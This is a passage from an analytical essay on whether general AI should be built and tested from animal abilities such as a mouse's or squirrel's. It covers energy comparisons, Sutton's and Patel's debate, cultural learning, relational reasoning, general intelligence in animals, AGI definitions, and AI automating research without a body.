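Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours. At the chips' maximum power of 700 watts, that comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours, or what about 6,200 human brains use in 20 years. Companies rarely publish such figures for their newest models, but Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 310,000 megawatt-hours, or what nearly 90,000 brains use in 20 years.

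Like Zador and colleagues' comparison with GPT-3, this one leaves out the brain's evolution. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If each of their brains had run on 20 watts for just one year, together they would have used about 20 billion megawatt-hours, more than 60,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. This total doesn't include the animals that came before people.

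Counting all of that against one 20-year-old would be unfair in the other direction, because everyone alive shares the inheritance. Users share a model's training too. Divided among 100 million people, the energy used to train Grok 4 would be about 3 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in less than a week. Answering their questions would take additional energy. The model also learned from text that people wrote, and the training figure doesn't include the energy their brains used to write it.

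The power a brain uses while it runs is a better guide for engineers, because it shows what is physically possible, however much evolution needed to produce the brain. Sutton and Javed want to build a system with a trillion weights that learns continually on 20 watts. Javed admits that this is impossible today, since just keeping that many weights in memory would probably take more power, but he expects it to become possible in five to ten years. Sutton reasons that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so engineers would need a version that runs on 2,000 watts now to reach 20 watts by then. If each doubling took two and a half years, efficiency would improve only sixteenfold, and the same version would still need 125 watts.

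## The case for starting from what only humans do

Sutton made the remark about squirrels in a September 2025 conversation with Patel, after Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies what distinguishes humans from other animals. Sutton asked why anyone would want to distinguish them, saying that what humans share with other animals is more interesting. Patel answered that no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, so anyone trying to replicate intelligence should want to know what enables people to do these things. Sutton replied that he found the opposite obvious, and called language "just a small veneer on the surface".

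Patel and Sutton agree on more of the facts than their dispute suggests. Patel gave Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic. Nobody could work out alone how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation copies its elders and makes small improvements. Sutton agreed, but considered this kind of learning a small addition to trial and error. He may be right that people need little mental machinery that squirrels lack, but that small difference may have large effects, and Patel may be right that it explains why people can make semiconductors.

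Sutton and Patel disagree about imitation. Sutton said that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without copying anyone, and that psychologists know of no basic animal learning process called imitation. Patel thinks children copy a great deal. The disagreement matters for AI because language models start by imitating people.

The rest of the disagreement is about what engineers should aim for. Sutton follows McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and by that definition a squirrel has a lot of it. Patel wants machines that can do what only human societies have done. Discoveries about squirrels cannot settle which aim engineers should choose, but evidence about how people differ from other animals could help them achieve Patel's.

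### Learning from other people

Henrich thinks people are clever mainly because they learn from one another. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes this as a shared "cultural brain", in which communities pool information and improve it over generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) attributes human brilliance to this sharing rather than to innate brainpower.

Henrich often cites lost explorers, who had human brains but lacked local knowledge. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers followed their example in eating nardoo, a fern that can be ground into flour, but apparently didn't prepare it the same way. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1 unless the cook removes the enzyme. Both men died, probably in part from vitamin B1 deficiency. Their companion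 John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha.

Experiments also suggest that children are unusually good at learning from others. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes tests that researchers gave to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-olds. The two groups did equally well on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social tasks, which included learning from a demonstration. In another experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching, but only children aged three or four copied all three stages. Sutton's point about imitation may hold for babies in their first months, but it doesn't hold much beyond that age.

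If Henrich is right, text is a sensible place for AI to start, because it is the largest record of what people have learned from one another. A robot squirrel that learned only from its own experience would have to rediscover all of it. But the Yandruwandha had no writing, and they showed one another how to prepare nardoo, a fern. Even a written recipe would help only a reader who could already grind and rinse. The argument for starting with text is therefore stronger for tasks like designing a semiconductor than for tasks like preparing nardoo.

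### Reasoning about relations

Darwin thought that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued in *Darwin's mistake* that the minds do differ in kind, because only people can reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, understanding that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse means comparing two relations and ignoring how different the animals look.

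Researchers test animals on a much simpler version, in which the animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a pair that doesn't match. Apes often fail until they have learned a token that stands for "same", and children under five often fail too. Crows and their relatives have passed versions with shapes, colours and sizes. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thought Penn and colleagues might be dismissing animals too quickly. Penn and colleagues answered such results by arguing that an animal can respond to how varied a picture looks without comparing any relations. That doubt is reasonable for matching shapes but harder to maintain as the tests become more varied.

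Gentner and Christie (2008) agreed that relational ability is central but considered language equally important. Comparing relations helps children learn language, and words for relations then make further comparisons easier. The apes that succeeded once they had a token for "same" fit this account well.

If people have a special mechanism for relations, a larger mouse brain would never reason as people do, and the building claim would be false. Language models can solve analogies, though nobody gave them a separate module for it. But a transformer compares each word with the others, which may amount to a mechanism for relations. Or the models may have picked up the ability from language, as Gentner and Christie would expect.

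### More of what other animals have

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that human intelligence can be explained without a special mechanism. They think human brains store more information and pass more of it between their systems in a given time because neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are more densely packed. They point out that people do better than other primates even at simple tasks unrelated to language or social life.

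| Task | Other animals | People |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to pick the odd one out of three objects, with 90% accuracy | Chimpanzees: 2,208 trials; monkeys: 3,508 | Aged 3–5: 203 trials; aged 6: 96 |
| Learn to tell sequences apart, with 90% accuracy | Macaques: 400 trials | 30 trials |
| Learn to recognise pictures | Baboons: 3,500–5,000 pictures in 3–5 years | Over 2,500 pictures in 5 hours |

A difference in the amount of memory can look like a difference in the kind of ability. Suppose an animal that can hold three items in mind hears the sequence ABAB. It can hold only ABA or BAB at once, and neither contains a repeated pair. An animal that can hold four items can notice that AB came twice. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts. A small gain in memory could therefore make a class of rules learnable, which would explain the results on relations without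 a new mechanism.

Some of the gap in the table may have other causes. A child usually realises that the experimenter wants something, while a monkey may take hundreds of trials to discover that there is a rule. Whales are also hard to explain by capacity alone, since in 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice as many as a person. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that a whale's neurons are spread more thinly, or that whales have no hands, but the second reply appeals to something other than capacity. They also accept that capacity is hard to measure directly. Until someone can measure it independently of performance, researchers risk assuming that whichever species does better has more of it.

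Of the three explanations, this one best supports the building claim. If a person is an ape with more capacity, engineers who had built an artificial ape could get most of the remaining human abilities by scaling it up. Cantlon and Piantadosi make the comparison with AI themselves and point out, as Sutton does, that general methods with more computing power have overtaken designs built on experts' knowledge. But developers have also scaled up networks that learned from text and never had an animal's abilities. The theory therefore supports adding capacity but doesn't show what kind of system engineers should add it to.

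The evidence suggests that people need both capacity and culture. Burke and Wills had human capacity but lacked the local culture, and they died. In the opposite case, researchers raised a bonobo from the age of three months with much the same language training as a human child. Over nine months of testing, the child went from about two meaningful units per utterance to more than three, while the bonobo stayed at just over one. Large language models combine great capacity with a huge written record of culture, which may be why they have come so far without starting as animals.

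### General intelligence in mice and apes

The testing claim depends on animals having general intelligence, not just a collection of special skills. A bird that stores food may remember thousands of hiding places but be ordinary at everything else. Burkart and colleagues treat special skills alone as the default assumption, which researchers have to disprove. Someone testing a robot mouse should likewise first suspect that it runs a bundle of separate programs.

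The usual evidence comes from giving many individuals the same set of varied tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, *g*, accounts for around 40 percent of the variation in their scores. The same is true of mice. In a typical study, each mouse learns a maze, a smell, a swimming route, a way to avoid an unpleasant stimulus and a signal for a shock. Mice that learn one of these quickly tend to learn the others quickly, and *g* usually accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the variation.

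Two further findings make it less likely that the factor only reflects how calm or strong a mouse is. Mice with a higher *g* were better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the familiar ones, and training mice's working memory raised their *g*. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, most bird species tested also show a general factor, though song sparrows do not.

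Results for chimpanzees are mixed. One analysis found no *g* in them, but it found none in two-year-old children either, which suggests a problem with the tests. A later study gave 99 chimpanzees a modified set of tests and did find *g*. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that when tasks are unreliable, a weak correlation may only reflect poor measurement.

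Positive correlations can mislead too. Arden and Zietsch (2017) made this objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. The mouse tasks all involve linking one thing with another, so a mouse that is good at forming such links would do well on all five even if it were good at little else. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* raises the same possibility. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) also warn that researchers who misuse the usual statistical method can find patterns that aren't there.

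The evidence for a general factor in mice is fairly good, but it only weakly supports the testing claim. A general factor describes how individuals of one species differ, so an ability that every mouse has to the same degree contributes nothing to it. A test that predicts other abilities in mice also may not predict them in machines, as the models' uneven results on Bugaud's rodent tasks suggest.

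### Definitions that leave out the body

The choice between Sutton's goal and Patel's also depends on what people mean by general AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Chollet and many who study animals prioritize the ability to learn what an unfamiliar situation requires.

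| Definition | Perception | Navigation | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically valuable work | Counts where paid work needs it | Counts where paid work needs it | Counts where paid work needs it |
| Well-educated adult | Two of ten areas, sight and hearing | One item within working memory | Left out, apart from details such as moving a pointer |
| Flexible adaptation | Not required in itself | Not required in itself | Not required in itself |

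Whether a machine without a body could meet the economic definition depends on the word "most". In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. An AI that did all of them would still fall short of half. It might meet the definition if it also did the paperwork in other jobs, such as nursing. But if AI made desk work cheap, physical work would become a larger share of what people pay for, and the machine would be further from "most".

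Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills and touch out of their definition because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Their choice fits the fact that people don't judge one another's intelligence by movement. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who had cerebral palsy and almost no control over his body, typed with a stick attached to his forehead and won the Whitbread Book of the Year award for 1987. A definition that required skilled movement would wrongly exclude him. But his case doesn't show that a mind can do without perception, which their definition includes.

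Their ten areas come from a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century of testing, and each is worth 10 points. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. Its results in individual areas are more favourable to the testing claim than the definition itself is:

| Areas | GPT-5 | Possible points |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics | 29 | 30 |
| Sight, hearing, working memory, storing new long-term memories | 14 | 40 |
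| Reasoning, retrieving memories, speed | 14 | 30 |

Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, 26 were in the four areas in the second row, all of which are abilities that other animals have in some form. It scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A mouse could not take these tests, which include recalling films and transcribing speech, and newer models may do better than these 2025 scores. Still, Zador and colleagues (including Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the definition) could have predicted this result, even though the definition covers no physical skills.

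The total depends heavily on what the test includes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory areas of the psychological theory. If those six counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on them, its total would fall from 57 to about 36 percent without any change in the model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that psychologists did not design the theory to judge AI, and that whoever adapts it has to choose the tests and weights and should disclose those choices.

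A further proposal separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls these depth and breadth, and credits the distinction to a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They wrote that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required. This seems the most sensible treatment, because it counts a robot's skills without making them a condition of general intelligence.

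### How AI could change the world without a body

Patel's goal may not require general AI. Some researchers use the term "transformative AI" for systems that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The main argument that such a system needs no body is based on AI research, in which researchers write code, run experiments and read the results, all on computers. If AI systems did this work, they could help build better AI systems, which would do the research faster.

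In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports how often its own agents complete research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, working without human help, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models. The company says that people are still central to AI development.

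These figures don't show that research is going almost twice as fast. If AI did a share *p* of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, then

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

With p at 46 percent, research could go at most 1.9 times as fast. The true share is probably lower, because the 46 percent covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over. The limit would be 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent, so the last few percent matter most, and some of those tasks involve physical objects.

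For example, an AI without a body can design a chip and check the design, but making the chip takes a factory where technicians install and repair machines, and running thousands of chips takes a building, cooling pipes and power lines. Biologists handle living cells, and nurses, plumbers and farm workers spend much of their day on physical work. Robots are not yet reliable enough for most of this, but people can do it by following an AI's instructions, so the AI doesn't need a body of its own.

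Automated researchers could also work on robotics, so engineers might reach animal abilities last and with a lot of their help. Progress in robotics would probably be slower than in mathematics, because a robot learning how cloth behaves has to wait for a real shirt to fall.

### Powerful but not general

Those who want AI to start from animal abilities can accept nearly all of this and reply that a powerful system need not be general. The printing press changed the world without any intelligence. A system that automated AI research might likewise be very powerful at tasks that it had practised and that a computer could check. Its gaps would appear when conditions changed, for instance when its usual data was wrong in a new way or a problem had no obvious measure of success.

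OpenAI's figures show that such a system can be uneven, but they are poor evidence that a body would help. Monitoring a training run and writing code both happen on a computer, so a missing body can't explain why the agents are so much better at one than the other. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory helps the defenders more, but it is much better support for starting with how animals learn than for starting with how they move.

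To test whether animal abilities matter for work without a body, researchers could take several AI systems that do equally well on written and programming tests but differ on tests of perception, navigation and learning. They could give all the systems the same office work for some months, then change the software, the rules or the quality of the data. If the systems with better animal abilities consistently coped better with the changes, the testing claim would have strong support. If the written tests predicted the results just as well, the animal tests would add little. People should do the same work for comparison, because they also get worse when their software is replaced.

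A second experiment could test whether animal abilities are a foundation for other kinds of thinking. Researchers would train one copy of a model on foraging and navigation in a simulated world, and another copy on more text, with the same amount of computing power. Both would then do unfamiliar tasks that involve no space or movement, such as taking over a badly documented accounting system. Better results from the copy trained on foraging would support the claim. The tasks need to exclude navigation because practice at navigation would improve it even if the claim were false.
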